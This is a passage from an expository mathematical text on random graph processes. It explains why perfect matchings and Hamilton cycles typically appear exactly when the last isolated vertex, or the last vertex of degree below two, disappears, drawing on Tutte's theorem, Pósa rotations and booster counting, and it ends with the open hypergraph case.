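The share of connected pairs and the yes-or-no test are the two ends of a range of measures, each giving the probability that s randomly chosen vertices all lie in the same component. Just before the connecting edge is added, only one vertex is isolated and the rest form a single component, so for s of at least 2 this probability is 1 − s/n. With a million vertices, it is 99.9998 per cent for a sample of two, 99.9 per cent for a thousand, 50 per cent for half a million and zero for all of them. The connecting edge raises each of these to 100 per cent, so the size of the change depends on how many vertices must be connected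 at once.

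## Proving that a perfect matching appears with the last isolated vertex

The connectivity proof could count cuts with no edges across them, because every disconnected graph has one, but a graph without a perfect matching has no equally obvious flaw to count. When n is even, there are (n − 1)(n − 3)…3·1 ways to pair up all the vertices, and the graph lacks a perfect matching if every such pairing needs at least one edge that the graph lacks.

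A large expected number of perfect matchings does not show that a random graph is likely to have one. In G(n,p) the expected number is about √2·(pn/e)^(n/2), which grows exponentially once the average degree passes e (about 2.72). With a million vertices, this happens at about 1.36 million edges, when some 66,000 vertices are still isolated and a perfect matching is impossible. The proofs therefore start from theorems that guarantee a specific flaw, a certificate of failure, in every graph without a perfect matching, because such flaws are few enough to count.

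### Hall's condition and Tutte's condition

In a bipartite graph, the vertices form two sides, L and R, and every edge joins a vertex in L to a vertex in R. Suppose L is a set of n workers and R a set of n jobs, with an edge wherever a worker can do a job. If some three workers can do only two jobs between them, one of the three goes without. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that every failure has this form. Write N(S) for the set of vertices with at least one neighbour in S. A bipartite graph with sides of equal size has a perfect matching if and only if

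|N(S)| ≥ |S| for every set S of vertices in L.

The smallest set that can break the condition is a single isolated vertex.

Hall's condition is not enough for graphs in general. In two separate triangles, every set S satisfies |N(S)| ≥ |S|, yet there is no perfect matching, because three vertices cannot be split into pairs. William Tutte found the right condition in 1947. Delete a set S of vertices from a graph G, and let odd(G − S) be the number of remaining components with an odd number of vertices. A perfect matching cannot pair up an odd component internally, so it must match at least one of the component's vertices to a vertex in S. Different components need different vertices in S, so there cannot be more odd components than vertices in S. Tutte proved that this is also sufficient: G has a perfect matching if and only if

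odd(G − S) ≤ |S| for every set S of vertices, including the empty set.

For the two triangles, the empty set is enough to rule out a perfect matching, since removing no vertices leaves two odd components. *The hitting time of clique factors* (Heckel, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) notes that Tutte's theorem has no known analogue for hypergraphs.

### The proof for bipartite graphs

Take a random bipartite graph with n vertices on each side, in which each of the n² possible edges is present with probability p = (ln n + c)/n. Suppose it has no perfect matching. Then some set of vertices on one side has fewer neighbours than members. Let S be a smallest such set and k its size.

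- S has exactly k − 1 neighbours. If it had fewer, one could drop any vertex from S, and the smaller set would still have too few neighbours.
- Each of these neighbours has at least two neighbours in S. If a vertex t had only one, say s, then dropping s would remove t from the neighbours as well. That would leave k − 1 vertices with at most k − 2 neighbours.
- k is at most (n + 1)/2. On the opposite side, n − k + 1 vertices have no neighbour in S, so all their neighbours lie among the n − k vertices outside S. They too form a set with too few neighbours, and S is no larger than the smallest such set.

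If k = 1, S is an isolated vertex. If k is at least 2, then S has at least 2k − 2 edges to its k − 1 neighbours and no edges to anything else. Li, in *Notes on Introduction to Random Graphs*, bounds the expected number of such sets by adding up the possibilities for each k. In a slightly sharper form, the bound for size k is

2 × C(n, k) × C(n, k−1) × C(k(k−1), 2k−2) × p^(2k−2) × (1 − p)^(k(n−k+1)),

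where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The first three factors count the choices of side, of S and of its neighbours. The fourth counts the possible positions for 2k − 2 edges between them. The last two are the probability that those edges are present and that S has no edges elsewhere.

For fixed k, the bound is of order ((ln n)²/n)^(k−1). With a million vertices on each side and c = 0, the bound is about 0.0002 for k = 2, 9 × 10^(−8) for k = 3 and 9 × 10^(−11) for k = 4. Each additional vertex in S reduces it by a factor of more than 250, until S contains about 1% of the vertices on its side. For larger sets, the probability of the missing edges alone gives bounds below 10^(−10,000).

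The probability that a graph of this size has neither an isolated vertex nor a perfect matching is therefore at most about 0.0002. The expected number of isolated vertices across both sides tends to 2e^(−c), so the probability of a perfect matching tends to exp(−2e^(−c)), which is 13.5 per cent at c = 0.

The second of the three facts makes the count work at the threshold. A shorter proof by Kohayakawa (2006), in *Random Graphs II*, uses only the missing edges, but it works only when p is more than four times the threshold. At the threshold, counting only missing edges gives an expected number of about a million for k = 2. Nearly all of this comes from pairs of isolated vertices, with each pair counted once for every vertex on the other side that could be their supposed neighbour.

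### Two leaves with the same neighbour

When k = 2, the set S consists of two leaves (vertices of degree 1) attached to the same vertex, and a matching can cover only one of them. This second local obstacle rules out a perfect matching in any graph, bipartite or not.

In G(n,p) there are about n²/2 ways to choose the two leaves and n ways to choose their common neighbour. Both edges to that neighbour are present with probability p², and at c = 0 all the other edges at the two leaves are missing with probability about 1/n². The expected number of pairs of leaves with a common neighbour is therefore about (ln n)²/(2n). For a million vertices this is about 0.0001, while the expected number of isolated vertices is about 1.

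Pairs of leaves with a shared neighbour are rare at the threshold because they mostly disappear much earlier. At average degree d, the expected number of isolated vertices is about n·e^(−d), and the expected number of these pairs is about n·d²·e^(−2d)/2. The exponent is doubled because both vertices must lack nearly all their possible edges. To leading order, the expected number of pairs therefore falls to 1 at half the average degree, after (n/4) ln n edges instead of (n/2) ln n. The factor d² delays this noticeably at practical sizes. With a million vertices, it happens at about 4.4 million edges, which is 63 per cent of the 6.9 million given by (n/2) ln n. About 160 isolated vertices remain at that point.

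Bollobás and Frieze made this hidden obstacle visible by excluding isolated vertices from the start. They drew a graph uniformly from all those with n vertices, m edges and minimum degree at least 1, where

m = (n/4) ln n + (n/2) ln ln n + cn.

The probability of a perfect matching then tends to exp(−e^(−4c)/8), where e^(−4c)/8 is the limiting expected number of pairs of leaves that share a neighbour. In the ordinary process, these pairs disappear before the last isolated vertex does, so the last isolated vertex determines when a perfect matching appears.

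### What changes in a general graph

The certificate is now a set S whose deletion leaves more than |S| odd components. When n is even, |S| and odd(G − S) have the same parity, because n is the size of S plus the sizes of the components. A violation therefore means at least |S| + 2 odd components, or at least three if S is a single vertex. Two leaves with a shared neighbour cause such a violation, because deleting the neighbour isolates both leaves and, in the simplest case, leaves the other n − 3 vertices in one component.

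Erdős and Rényi used Tutte's theorem in 1966 to find the threshold for perfect matchings. Li's outline of their proof divides the possible violations of Tutte's condition by the size r of the set S. If r is large, one vertex from each odd component gives r + 2 vertices with no edges among them, and a random graph at this density has no edge-free set that big. For intermediate r, the proof also uses the graph's connectedness, which is almost certain. Each odd component must then have an edge to S, and counting these edges makes the bound small enough.

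The case of small r takes the most work. Deleting S then leaves one component with nearly all the vertices, and the other odd components are small and have few edges to S. There are more of these small components than vertices in S, so at least two must share a neighbor in S. The proof reduces this case to two components that share a neighbor and together have at most eight vertices and at most eight edges leaving them. The probability that such a configuration exists is at most of order (ln n)^8/n.

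Bollobás and Frieze show, without using Tutte's theorem, that a matching that is not perfect is easy to enlarge. Suppose a largest matching misses two vertices, v and w. They cannot be adjacent, since adding the edge vw would give a larger matching. If v is adjacent to a vertex x that is matched to y, then replacing the edge xy by vx gives a matching of the same size that covers v and misses y. Repeating this exchange changes which vertex is missed.

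The gap can move to more vertices when sets of vertices have many neighbours outside themselves. The proof first matches every leaf to its neighbour, which is possible unless two leaves share one. The remaining graph is an expander, in which every set of up to n/8,000 vertices has at least as many outside neighbours as members. So at least n/8,000 vertices can be the first gap, and for each of them at least n/8,000 can be the second. Joining any such pair by an edge would enlarge the matching, and these pairs make up at least one in 64 million of all vertex pairs.

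That fraction is tiny but does not shrink as n grows, so 64,000,000 × ln n random edges would all miss these pairs with probability about 1/n. Bollobás and Frieze apply this to edges already in the graph, colouring that many of them green at random and treating them as if they arrived last. If the whole graph had no perfect matching, then for most colourings none of the green edges would enlarge the matching left by the other edges, and it is very unlikely that they would all fail to do so.

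The constants in the argument do not matter as n tends to infinity, but they make it uninformative for a graph with a million vertices. It would require 880 million green edges, and the graph has only about 7 million edges in total. At the connectivity threshold, a graph has enough edges to colour only if it has more than 128 million vertices.

### Four vertices again

Of the 20 equally likely graphs with four vertices and three edges, four are stars, in which all three edges meet at one vertex. Deleting the centre of a star leaves three odd components, so a star violates Tutte's condition and a perfect matching appears only when the fourth edge is added.

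All the other runs have a perfect matching as soon as the last isolated vertex is gone. The table groups the runs by their first three edges.

| First three edges | Probability | Last isolated vertex goes | Graph is connected | Perfect matching appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two disjoint | 1/5 | at edge 2 | at edge 3 | at edge 2 |
| First two share a vertex, and the third extends them to a path | 2/5 | at edge 3 | at edge 3 | at edge 3 |
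| Star | 1/5 | at edge 3 | at edge 3 | at edge 4 |
| Triangle | 1/5 | at edge 4 | at edge 4 | at edge 4 |

The edge that removes the last isolated vertex also connects the graph with probability 4/5, and it completes a perfect matching with the same probability. Connectivity comes later if an isolated edge remains, and the matching comes later if leaves share a neighbour. These delays never occur in the same run, so all three events happen at the same edge in only 3/5 of the runs.

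### From one edge count to the exact edge

The proofs so far compare the two properties at a single density. In the bipartite case, a small change to the count covers the whole critical window. Let p increase from p₁ = (ln n − ln ln n)/n to p₂ = (ln n + ln ln n)/n, and suppose that at some moment in between a set S of size k ≥ 2 is a smallest certificate of failure. The edges that S lacks at that moment were also missing at p₁, and the 2k − 2 edges that it has are still present at p₂. So it is enough to count the sets whose missing edges are absent at p₁ and whose 2k − 2 edges are present at p₂. In the earlier bound, this replaces p with p₁ in the last factor and with p₂ in the factor before it, which multiplies the bound only by powers of ln n.

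For k = 2 the new bound is of order (ln n)⁴/n. With a million vertices on each side, the bound is about 5 per cent, while a direct estimate of the actual failure rate is about one run in 10,000. The bound is so much higher because it combines the sparsest moment with the densest. Simkin describes the result as the well-known hitting-time version of the bipartite theorem of Erdős and Rényi.

For general graphs, we can start from m₁, the earlier of the two edge counts in the connectivity proof, when there are about ln n isolated vertices on average. With high probability, each of these gets its first edge before m₂, and these edges lead to distinct vertices that were not isolated at m₁. We call those distinct vertices partners and set them aside along with the vertices that were isolated at m₁.

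The remaining graph should also have a perfect matching. It has an even number of vertices, since n is even and the vertices set aside come in pairs. The partners are a random selection of the vertices that already had edges, and deleting a few random vertices from a random graph leaves a slightly smaller random graph. The result for a single edge count therefore applies, and with high probability the remaining graph has a perfect matching, provided that deleting the partners has not isolated any more vertices. Deleting them isolates another vertex only if some partner was that vertex's only neighbour, which has a probability of about 0.2 per cent with a million vertices. Matching each formerly isolated vertex to its partner then completes a perfect matching of the whole graph as soon as the last isolated vertex gains an edge.

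Nearly every failure in a large graph occurs because two leaves still share their only neighbour when the last isolated vertex disappears. The method used to estimate connectivity failures gives a probability of about ((ln n)² − 0.85 ln n + 0.82)/n here. For a million vertices, that is one run in 5,600, compared with one in 75,000 for connectivity. Pairs of leaves with a shared neighbour are about ln n times as common as isolated edges, because the neighbour can be any of n vertices and this structure needs only one more edge. Both probabilities still tend to zero, so for even n all three hitting times are equal with high probability. Kohayakawa states the theorem in this form.

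A hitting-time theorem gives little information about much denser graphs, where an isolated vertex and a missing perfect matching are both very unlikely but one could still be a thousand times likelier than the other. Alon and Krivelevich (2018) rule this out in *Random graph's Hamiltonicity is strongly tied to its minimum degree*. They sketch a proof that, for n even and every choice of p, the probability of having no perfect matching is 1 + o(1) times the probability of having an isolated vertex (o(1) tends to zero as n grows). At twice the threshold, for example, a graph with a million vertices has an isolated vertex with probability about one in a million, while the expected number of pairs of leaves with a shared neighbour is about 4 × 10^(−16). Almost all the rare graphs that have no perfect matching at this density fail because of an isolated vertex.

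### When the number of vertices is odd

If n is odd, every matching misses at least one vertex, so the goal is a matching that misses exactly one. To apply Tutte's theorem, we add a vertex joined to all the others. The enlarged graph has a perfect matching exactly when the original has a matching that misses one vertex, and the condition on the original becomes odd(G − S) ≤ |S| + 1 for every vertex set S.

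The local obstacle also changes, because the matching can miss one isolated vertex but not two. With high probability, it appears when the number of isolated vertices falls from two to one. The last isolated vertex gets its first edge after another n/2 edges on average, or about half a million in a graph with a million and one vertices. The limiting probability of such a matching at m = (n/2)(ln n + c) is the probability of having at most one isolated vertex, (1 + e^(−c))·exp(−e^(−c)). At c = 0 this is 74 per cent, twice the value for even n.

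For odd n, the two hitting times coincide again if we ask for a slightly stronger property, that every vertex is covered by some matching that misses only one vertex. A graph with an isolated vertex cannot have this property. When the last isolated vertex gains an edge, with high probability there is a matching that misses only one vertex, u. This matching covers every other vertex, so it remains to cover u. Since u is not isolated, it has a neighbour x, which is matched to some vertex y. Replacing xy by ux gives a matching that covers u and misses only y. With high probability, then, the stronger property appears with the edge that removes the last isolated vertex.

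## Proving that a Hamilton cycle appears when every vertex has two edges

The proofs for connectivity and perfect matchings rest on theorems that guarantee a recognisable flaw in every graph without the property. No usable theorem of this kind is known for Hamilton cycles. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamilton cycle is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, and Bradač and Janzer conclude in *Hamiltonicity of regular sublinear expanders* (2026) that a simple characterisation is unlikely to exist. Anyone can check a proposed Hamilton cycle by following it. If every graph without one had a flaw that was just as easy to check, such as a set that violates Tutte's condition, then a "no" answer would be easy to check for every problem in NP, and few complexity theorists believe that it is.

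Some conditions guarantee a Hamilton cycle but require far more edges. The best known is Dirac's theorem, which says that a graph with n ≥ 3 vertices has a Hamilton cycle if every vertex has degree at least n/2. In a graph with a million vertices, every vertex would need at least 500,000 edges, whereas the random graph process typically reaches minimum degree 2 when the average degree is only about 17.

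The proof therefore starts from a longest path instead of looking for flaws. It shows that edges already in the graph can lengthen the path or close it into a cycle.

### When two edges at every vertex are not enough

Two triangles that share a vertex form a five-vertex graph with minimum degree 2 but no Hamilton cycle, because a closed route through every vertex would have to pass through the shared one twice. A graph in which two vertices are each joined to the same three others, with no edges among those three, also has minimum degree 2 but no Hamilton cycle, whether or not the two are joined to each other. No other five-vertex graph has this combination. The random graph process passes through one of these graphs with probability 4/21, so on five vertices a Hamilton cycle appears as soon as the minimum degree reaches 2 with probability 17/21, or about 81 per cent.

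In a large graph near the threshold, the most common obstacle of this kind is a vertex with three neighbours of degree 2. A Hamilton cycle must use both edges at each of these neighbours, so it would have to use three edges at the vertex they share. Two vertices of degree 2 with the same two neighbours are also an obstacle, because a Hamilton cycle would have to use all four of their edges, which already form a cycle on four vertices.

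These obstacles usually disappear long before the last vertex gets its second edge. To leading order, the expected number of vertices with three neighbours of degree 2 falls to 1 after (n/6) ln n edges, a third of the time needed for minimum degree 2. With a million vertices, this happens at about 4.1 million edges, compared with about 8.5 million for minimum degree 2. Frieze (2019), in *Hamilton Cycles in Random Graphs*, describes a theorem by Bollobás, Fenner and Frieze that reveals this hidden obstacle. They drew a graph uniformly from all those with minimum degree at least 2 and

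m = (n/6)(ln n + 6 ln ln n + c)

edges. The probability of a Hamilton cycle then tends to exp(−e^(−c)/4374), where e^(−c)/4374 is the limiting expected number of vertices with three neighbours of degree 2.

The method used to estimate failures for connectivity and matchings gives a much smaller failure probability for Hamilton cycles. If these small obstacles cause nearly all the failures, the two hitting times differ with probability (ln n)³/n² to leading order. For a million vertices, a more exact estimate is roughly one run in 300 million.

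A proof that a Hamilton cycle exists must rule out not only a list of small obstacles but also graphs that have no visible defect and still lack a Hamilton cycle. For example, the Petersen graph has no Hamilton cycle, even though each of its ten vertices has degree 3 and deleting any s of them (s ≥ 1) leaves at most s pieces.

### Rotating a path

Erdős and Rényi asked in their 1960 paper how many random edges give a path through every vertex. According to Frieze, the breakthrough came in 1976, when Lajos Pósa proved that a constant multiple of n ln n edges is enough for a Hamilton cycle. His method turned one long path into many others.

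Let x₀, x₁, …, x_h be the vertices of a path in order, and suppose the graph also has an edge from the last vertex x_h to an earlier vertex x_i, where i < h − 1. A rotation adds this edge to the path and removes the edge between x_i and x_(i+1). The result is

x₀, x₁, …, x_i, x_h, x_(h−1), …, x_(i+1).

This path has the same vertices and the same starting point, but it ends at x_(i+1).

For example, take the path 1–2–3–4–5–6 and one further edge, 3–6. Adding 3–6 to the path and removing 3–4 gives 1–2–3–6–5–4, which ends at 4. The only rotation of this new path restores the original, so with vertex 1 fixed, the path can end at 4 or at 6.

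This graph has no Hamilton cycle, because vertex 1 has only one edge. Adding 1–6 would complete the cycle 1–2–3–4–5–6–1, and adding 1–4 would complete 1–2–3–6–5–4–1. None of the other seven missing edges would complete a cycle through all six vertices. With the original path alone, we can see only that 1–6 would work, and with the rotation we can see that 1–4 would too.

### Pósa's lemma

Let P be a longest path in a graph, and let R be the set of all last vertices, including the original one, that rotations can produce while the first vertex stays fixed. By Pósa's lemma, every neighbour of R outside R lies immediately before or after a member of R on the original path P. In the example, R consists of 4 and 6, and its outside neighbours are 3 and 5.

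To prove the lemma, we show that a vertex y has no neighbour in R if y is neither in R nor next to a member of R on P.

If y is not on P, then no edge joins y to a member of R. Such an edge would extend one of the rotated paths, which is impossible because P is a longest path.

Suppose y is on P. As Montgomery (2018) makes explicit in *Topics in random graphs*, whenever a rotation removes an edge, one end of that edge becomes the new last vertex. Neither y nor its neighbours on P ever become the last vertex, so no rotation removes an edge of P at y. Every rotated path therefore has the same vertices next to y as P has. If y were adjacent to some x in R, a rotation of the path ending at x would remove one of the path's edges at y. The other end of that edge would become the last vertex and so belong to R, contradicting the choice of y.

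The lemma gives a lower bound on the size of R. Each member of R has at most one vertex immediately before it on P and one immediately after it, and the last vertex of P, which is in R, has none after it. So R has at most 2|R| − 1 outside neighbours. Suppose the graph is an expander in which every set of at most k vertices has at least twice as many outside neighbours as members. Then R has more than k members, so rotations produce at least k + 1 different endpoints.

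### Counting the boosters

A booster is a missing edge that, when added, creates a Hamilton cycle or makes the longest path longer. In the six-vertex example, 1–4 and 1–6 are the only boosters. Adding at most n boosters, one after another, gives any graph on n vertices a Hamilton cycle.

Krivelevich uses Pósa's lemma to derive a lower bound on the number of boosters. The bound applies to a connected graph that has no Hamilton cycle and in which every set of up to k vertices has at least twice as many neighbours outside the set as it has members.

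1. Take a longest path from x₀ and any endpoint y that rotations can produce. An edge between x₀ and y would close the path into a cycle on the same vertices.
2. If the cycle contained every vertex, it would be a Hamilton cycle. Otherwise, since the graph is connected, some edge would lead from the cycle to a vertex outside it. Opening the cycle beside that edge and adding the new vertex would give a longer path.
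3. So x₀ and y cannot already be adjacent, and the missing edge between them is a booster.
4. There are at least k + 1 choices for y. For each, we can fix y and rotate the other end of the path, which again gives at least k + 1 endpoints.

This produces (k + 1)² pairs of a fixed end and a rotated end. Each missing edge appears in at most two pairs, one for each choice of fixed end, so there are at least (k + 1)²/2 boosters.

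For k = n/4, the bound is more than n²/32, which is at least one in 16 pairs of vertices. Bollobás and Frieze's argument for matchings guaranteed that one in 64 million pairs was useful.

Expansion by a factor of two does not itself guarantee a Hamilton cycle. For example, a complete bipartite graph with n/2 − 1 vertices on one side and n/2 + 1 on the other expands by this factor for all sets of up to n/5 vertices if n is large. But a Hamilton cycle would have to alternate between sides of unequal size, which is impossible, so the graph still needs a booster.

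### Why no edges may be added at the end

If the process could continue, random edges would supply the boosters. In an expander with k = n/4, each new edge is a booster with probability at least 1/16, so slightly more than 16n further edges would almost certainly be enough. This number becomes negligible compared with (n/2) ln n as n grows, although for a million vertices it is still about twice the number of edges already in the graph. The argument therefore gives the sharp threshold, but it doesn't prove the hitting-time theorem, which allows no further edges.

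*Hamiltonicity of expanders* (Draganić, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to reserve some random edges and add them later. At the hitting time, however, the reserved edges may include ones that the cycle needs. With a million vertices and 8.22 million edges, an average of about ten vertices have degree 2, and a Hamilton cycle needs all 20 of their edges. Holding back a random tenth of the graph's edges would leave all 20 in place with a probability of only about 12 per cent. The number of degree-2 vertices grows with n, so this probability tends to zero.

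Krivelevich finds a very sparse expander inside the hitting-time graph, then looks for the expander's boosters among the graph's other edges. Because these edges are already present, he doesn't have to reserve any or add any to the graph.

### What the graph looks like at the hitting time

With high probability, the minimum degree reaches 2 between m₁ = (n/2) ln n and m₂ = n ln n edges. For a million vertices, these are 6.9 and 13.8 million. The proof calls a vertex small if its degree is less than d₀ = δ ln n, where δ is a small constant. Alon and Krivelevich use δ = 0.001, while the average degree is at least ln n. Krivelevich shows that, with high probability, the graph at the hitting time has all of the following properties:

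1. Every vertex has at least two edges, and none has more than 10 ln n.
2. At most n^0.3 vertices are small.
3. No path of four or fewer edges joins two small vertices, and no small vertex lies on a cycle of four or fewer edges.
4. Any set U of at most n/√(ln n) vertices has at most |U|(ln n)^(3/4) edges inside it.
5. If W is disjoint from such a set U and at most (ln n)^(1/4) times as large, then at most d₀|U|/2 edges run between U and W.
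6. Any two disjoint sets of n/√(ln n) vertices have at least n/2 edges between them.

Property 3 rules out the obstacles described earlier. If a vertex has three neighbours of degree 2, those neighbours are at most two edges apart. If two triangles share a vertex, their vertices of degree 2 are also at most two edges apart.

Small vertices are far apart because they are rare and their edges lead to almost random vertices. With a million vertices and 8.22 million edges, there are about 50 pairs of degree-2 vertices. The expected number of these pairs within four edges of each other is about 0.055.

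Krivelevich proves property 3 at the hitting time by using the two fixed edge counts, m₁ and m₂, much as the connectivity proof does. At m₁, the probability that a short path joins two small vertices is at most of order (ln n)⁴/n^0.8. Adding edges cannot make an ordinary vertex small, so a new edge could create a forbidden path only if both its ends were within three edges of a vertex that was small at m₁. At most about n^0.3(10 ln n)³ vertices are this close, so the probability that some edge added between m₁ and m₂ joins two of them tends to zero.

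### A sparse expander inside the graph

We build the sparse expander Γ₀ by keeping every edge at each small vertex and, for each other vertex, d₀ of its edges chosen at random. Γ₀ has at most d₀n edges, which for δ = 0.001 is at most 0.2 per cent of the edges in the whole graph.

With high probability, any two disjoint sets of n/√(ln n) vertices still have an edge between them in Γ₀. We must now check that every set S of at most n/4 vertices has at least 2|S| neighbours outside S. We divide S into its small vertices, S₁, and the rest, S₂.

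- Suppose S₂ has at most n/√(ln n) vertices. No two small vertices are adjacent or share a neighbour, so S₁ has at least 2|S₁| neighbours. Each vertex in S₂ kept at least d₀ edges. By properties 4 and 5, these edges cannot all stay within S₂ or lead to a set only slightly larger than S₂, so S₂ has at least |S₂|(ln n)^(1/4) neighbours. The two neighbourhoods can overlap, but by property 3 the overlap is at most |S₂|. For large n, the total is therefore at least 2|S|.
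- If S₂ is larger, at most n/√(ln n) vertices outside it can fail to be its neighbours. This leaves at least n/2 neighbours outside S, which is at least 2|S|.

Γ₀ is also connected. Otherwise it would have a component with at most n/2 vertices, and half of that component would need twice as many neighbours outside itself as there are vertices in the other half.

### Why some booster is always present

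Γ₀ either has a Hamilton cycle or has more than n²/32 boosters. The full graph lacks an edge between nearly every pair of vertices, so it might contain none of these boosters. For a single expander fixed in advance, having no boosters in the graph would be extremely unlikely. But Γ₀ was chosen by looking at the graph, and after each booster is added, the next expander depends on the previous choices. The proof therefore has to cover every sparse expander that the graph might contain.

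Consider G(n,p) with p = (ln n)/n, and let Γ be a possible expander with i edges and no Hamilton cycle. The proof fails for Γ only if the random graph contains all i edges of Γ and none of its boosters. These two conditions concern different pairs of vertices, so the probability is at most

p^i × (1 − p)^(n²/32) ≤ p^i × exp(−(n ln n)/32).

There are at most C(N, i) such expanders, where N is again the number of possible edges. Multiplying by this number gives a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure for all of them:

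C(N, i) × p^i × exp(−(n ln n)/32) ≤ (eNp/i)^i × exp(−(n ln n)/32).

With i = 0.001 n ln n, the factor (eNp/i)^i is about exp(0.0072 n ln n). The exponent 1/32 is about 0.031, so the whole bound is about exp(−0.024 n ln n), which tends to zero. Smaller values of i give smaller bounds, and allowing n extra edges for boosters does not change the leading term.

The bound works only while Γ has less than about 1.1 per cent of the graph's edges, and Γ₀ meets this condition because it has at most 0.2 per cent. If Γ could contain all of the roughly (n ln n)/2 edges in the graph, the first factor would be about exp(0.5 n ln n), far too large for the factor from the missing boosters to offset.

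The bound is also small enough that its sum over every edge count from m₁ to m₂ still tends to zero, whereas in the connectivity proof the failure probabilities for each step summed to more than 1. So with high probability, the graph at the hitting time contains a booster for every sparse expander inside it that has no Hamilton cycle.

We build the cycle starting from Γ₀. If Γ₀ has no Hamilton cycle, we add a booster that is already in the hitting-time graph. The enlarged graph is still an expander, because adding edges cannot remove any of a set's outside neighbours. It still has at most d₀n + n edges, so if it has no Hamilton cycle, the same argument gives another booster. After at most n additions, the expander has a Hamilton cycle whose edges all belong to the hitting-time graph.

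This proof does not cover graphs of realistic size. With δ = 0.001, a vertex of degree 2 counts as small only when ln n exceeds 2,000, so n must have at least 869 digits. The estimate of one failure in 300 million runs comes instead from counting small obstacles directly.

A more recent theorem allows a proof without boosters. Draganić and colleagues proved that a graph on n vertices has a Hamilton cycle if it meets two conditions for a large enough constant C. Every set of fewer than n/(2C) vertices must have at least C times as many outside neighbours as members, and any two disjoint sets of at least n/(2C) vertices must have an edge between them. The hitting-time graph fails the first condition because it has a vertex with only two neighbours. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Hitting time for Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom graphs*, whose proof also covers processes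 on certain sparser host graphs. They delete the scattered low-degree vertices and, for each one, add an artificial edge between two of its neighbours. They then find a Hamilton cycle that uses all the artificial edges and replace each of these edges with the path through the deleted vertex.

### The limit law and who proved what

Komlós and Szemerédi showed in a 1983 paper that a random graph with n vertices and m = (n/2)(ln n + ln ln n + c) edges has a Hamilton cycle with probability tending to exp(−e^(−c)). The probability that the minimum degree is at least 2 has the same limit. The journal reprinted the paper as *Limit distribution for the existence of Hamiltonian cycles in a random graph* (2006).

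Papers differ in how they credit the hitting-time theorem. Chen and colleagues, like Krivelevich, credit Bollobás and, independently, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi. Katsamaktsis and Letzter (2024), in *Building graphs with high minimum degree on a budget*, write that Komlós and Szemerédi claimed it in 1983 and that Bollobás proved it a year later. Papers also differ in whom they credit for the earlier result on how many edges are enough with high probability. Draganić and colleagues credit Bollobás and, independently, Komlós and Szemerédi. Frieze also credits Korshunov, whose paper appeared in 1977, as do Katsamaktsis and Letzter.

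### When failure is already rare

Alon and Krivelevich's comparison of failure probabilities for perfect matchings has a counterpart for Hamilton cycles, which is their main theorem. For every choice of p,

P(no Hamilton cycle) = (1 + o(1)) × P(minimum degree below 2).

Near the threshold, this follows from the limit law. For somewhat larger p, up to 100(ln n)/n, the proof uses boosters again, but it is no longer enough for the failure probability to tend to zero. The proof therefore shows that each of the other required properties fails with probability much smaller than the probability that some vertex has degree below 2. For example, having two small vertices close together requires two rare events, so its probability falls much faster than that of having a single vertex of degree 0 or 1.

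When p is between 100(ln n)/n and 0.01, a similar argument works, and the graph is much less likely to have more than one small vertex than to have minimum degree below 2. When p is above 0.01, the proof removes a vertex of minimum degree instead of using boosters. A theorem of Chvátal and Erdős then shows that the remaining graph has a path through all its vertices between any two endpoints. Adding the removed vertex to such a path between two of its neighbours gives a Hamilton cycle of the whole graph.

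With a million vertices and p = 2(ln n)/n, the probability that the minimum degree is below 2 is about 29 in a million. The expected number of vertices with three neighbours of degree 2 is below 10^(−18), and so is the expected number of pairs of degree-2 vertices with the same two neighbours.

### Several Hamilton cycles with no edge in common

Bollobás and Frieze proved that, for fixed k, the edge that raises the minimum degree to 2k also completes k edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles with high probability. For a million vertices, the median number of edges needed is about 8.5 million for minimum degree 2 and about 10.9 million for minimum degree 4, so a second edge-disjoint Hamilton cycle typically takes about 2.3 million more edges.

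The booster method also proves this theorem. Suppose the minimum degree is 2k and we have found fewer than k edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles. Together they use at most 2k − 2 edges at each vertex, so removing them leaves every vertex with at least two. *Hitting time of edge disjoint Hamilton cycles in random subgraph processes* (Alon and Krivelevich, 2021) shows that whichever cycles are removed, the remaining graph still contains a sparse expander. Alon and Krivelevich lengthen the expander's longest path by adding pairs of edges it lacks, rather than single boosters, and prove that the remaining graph always contains a suitable pair. Repeating this step produces the next cycle.

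Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to values of k that grow with n, up to a small constant times ln n. Several papers together show that, for every p, a random graph with edge probability p has as many disjoint Hamilton cycles as its minimum degree allows, with high probability. In the July 2026 version of his bibliography, Frieze still lists as an open question whether the corresponding hitting times coincide throughout the process.

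### What the last edge completes

At the hitting time, the graph typically gains a huge number of Hamilton cycles, all of which use the last edge added because none existed before it. Frieze cites a result by Glebov and Krivelevich that the number is at least ((1 − o(1))(ln n)/e)^n with high probability. For a million vertices, ((ln n)/e)^n has about 700,000 digits.

Adding this edge does not change the length of the longest path, because removing it from any of the new Hamilton cycles leaves a path through all n vertices that was already in the graph. Paths through nearly all the vertices appear much earlier. Krivelevich shows that for any fixed ε > 0, a constant average degree is enough for a path that misses at most a fraction ε of the vertices.

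## Proving the result for hypergraphs, where no simple test exists

In an r-uniform hypergraph, each edge joins r vertices instead of two. We call these edges hyperedges, or triples when r = 3. A vertex is isolated if it lies in no hyperedge, and a perfect matching is a set of disjoint hyperedges that together cover every vertex. Suppose 900 people must form teams of three, but only some groups of three are willing to work together. A perfect matching divides everyone into 300 willing teams.

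The random hypergraph process adds missing hyperedges one by one in uniformly random order. In 1979, Eli Shamir asked Erdős how many random hyperedges make a perfect matching likely when r divides n. Erdős wrote that one can usually guess the answer to such problems almost at once, but "here we have no idea", as Kahn (2019) recalls in *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem*.

The natural guess today is that isolated vertices are again the last obstacle. Each hyperedge covers r vertices, which is like drawing r coupons at once, so the last isolated vertex disappears after about (n/r) ln n hyperedges. With n = 900 and r = 3, that is about 2,040 of the 121 million possible triples.

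### Why the methods for graphs fail

A test like Hall's or Tutte's is unlikely to exist for hypergraphs of triples, because deciding whether such a hypergraph has a perfect matching is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a graph has a Hamilton cycle.

Six vertices are enough to show the difficulty. A perfect matching then consists of two disjoint triples, and the 20 possible triples form ten such pairs. We can choose one triple from each pair so that every vertex lies in five of the chosen triples and every two vertices lie together in exactly two. No vertex is short of triples or neighbours, but any two of the chosen triples overlap, so there is no perfect matching. In the random process on six vertices, only 38 per cent of runs gain a perfect matching at the same step as they lose their last isolated vertex.

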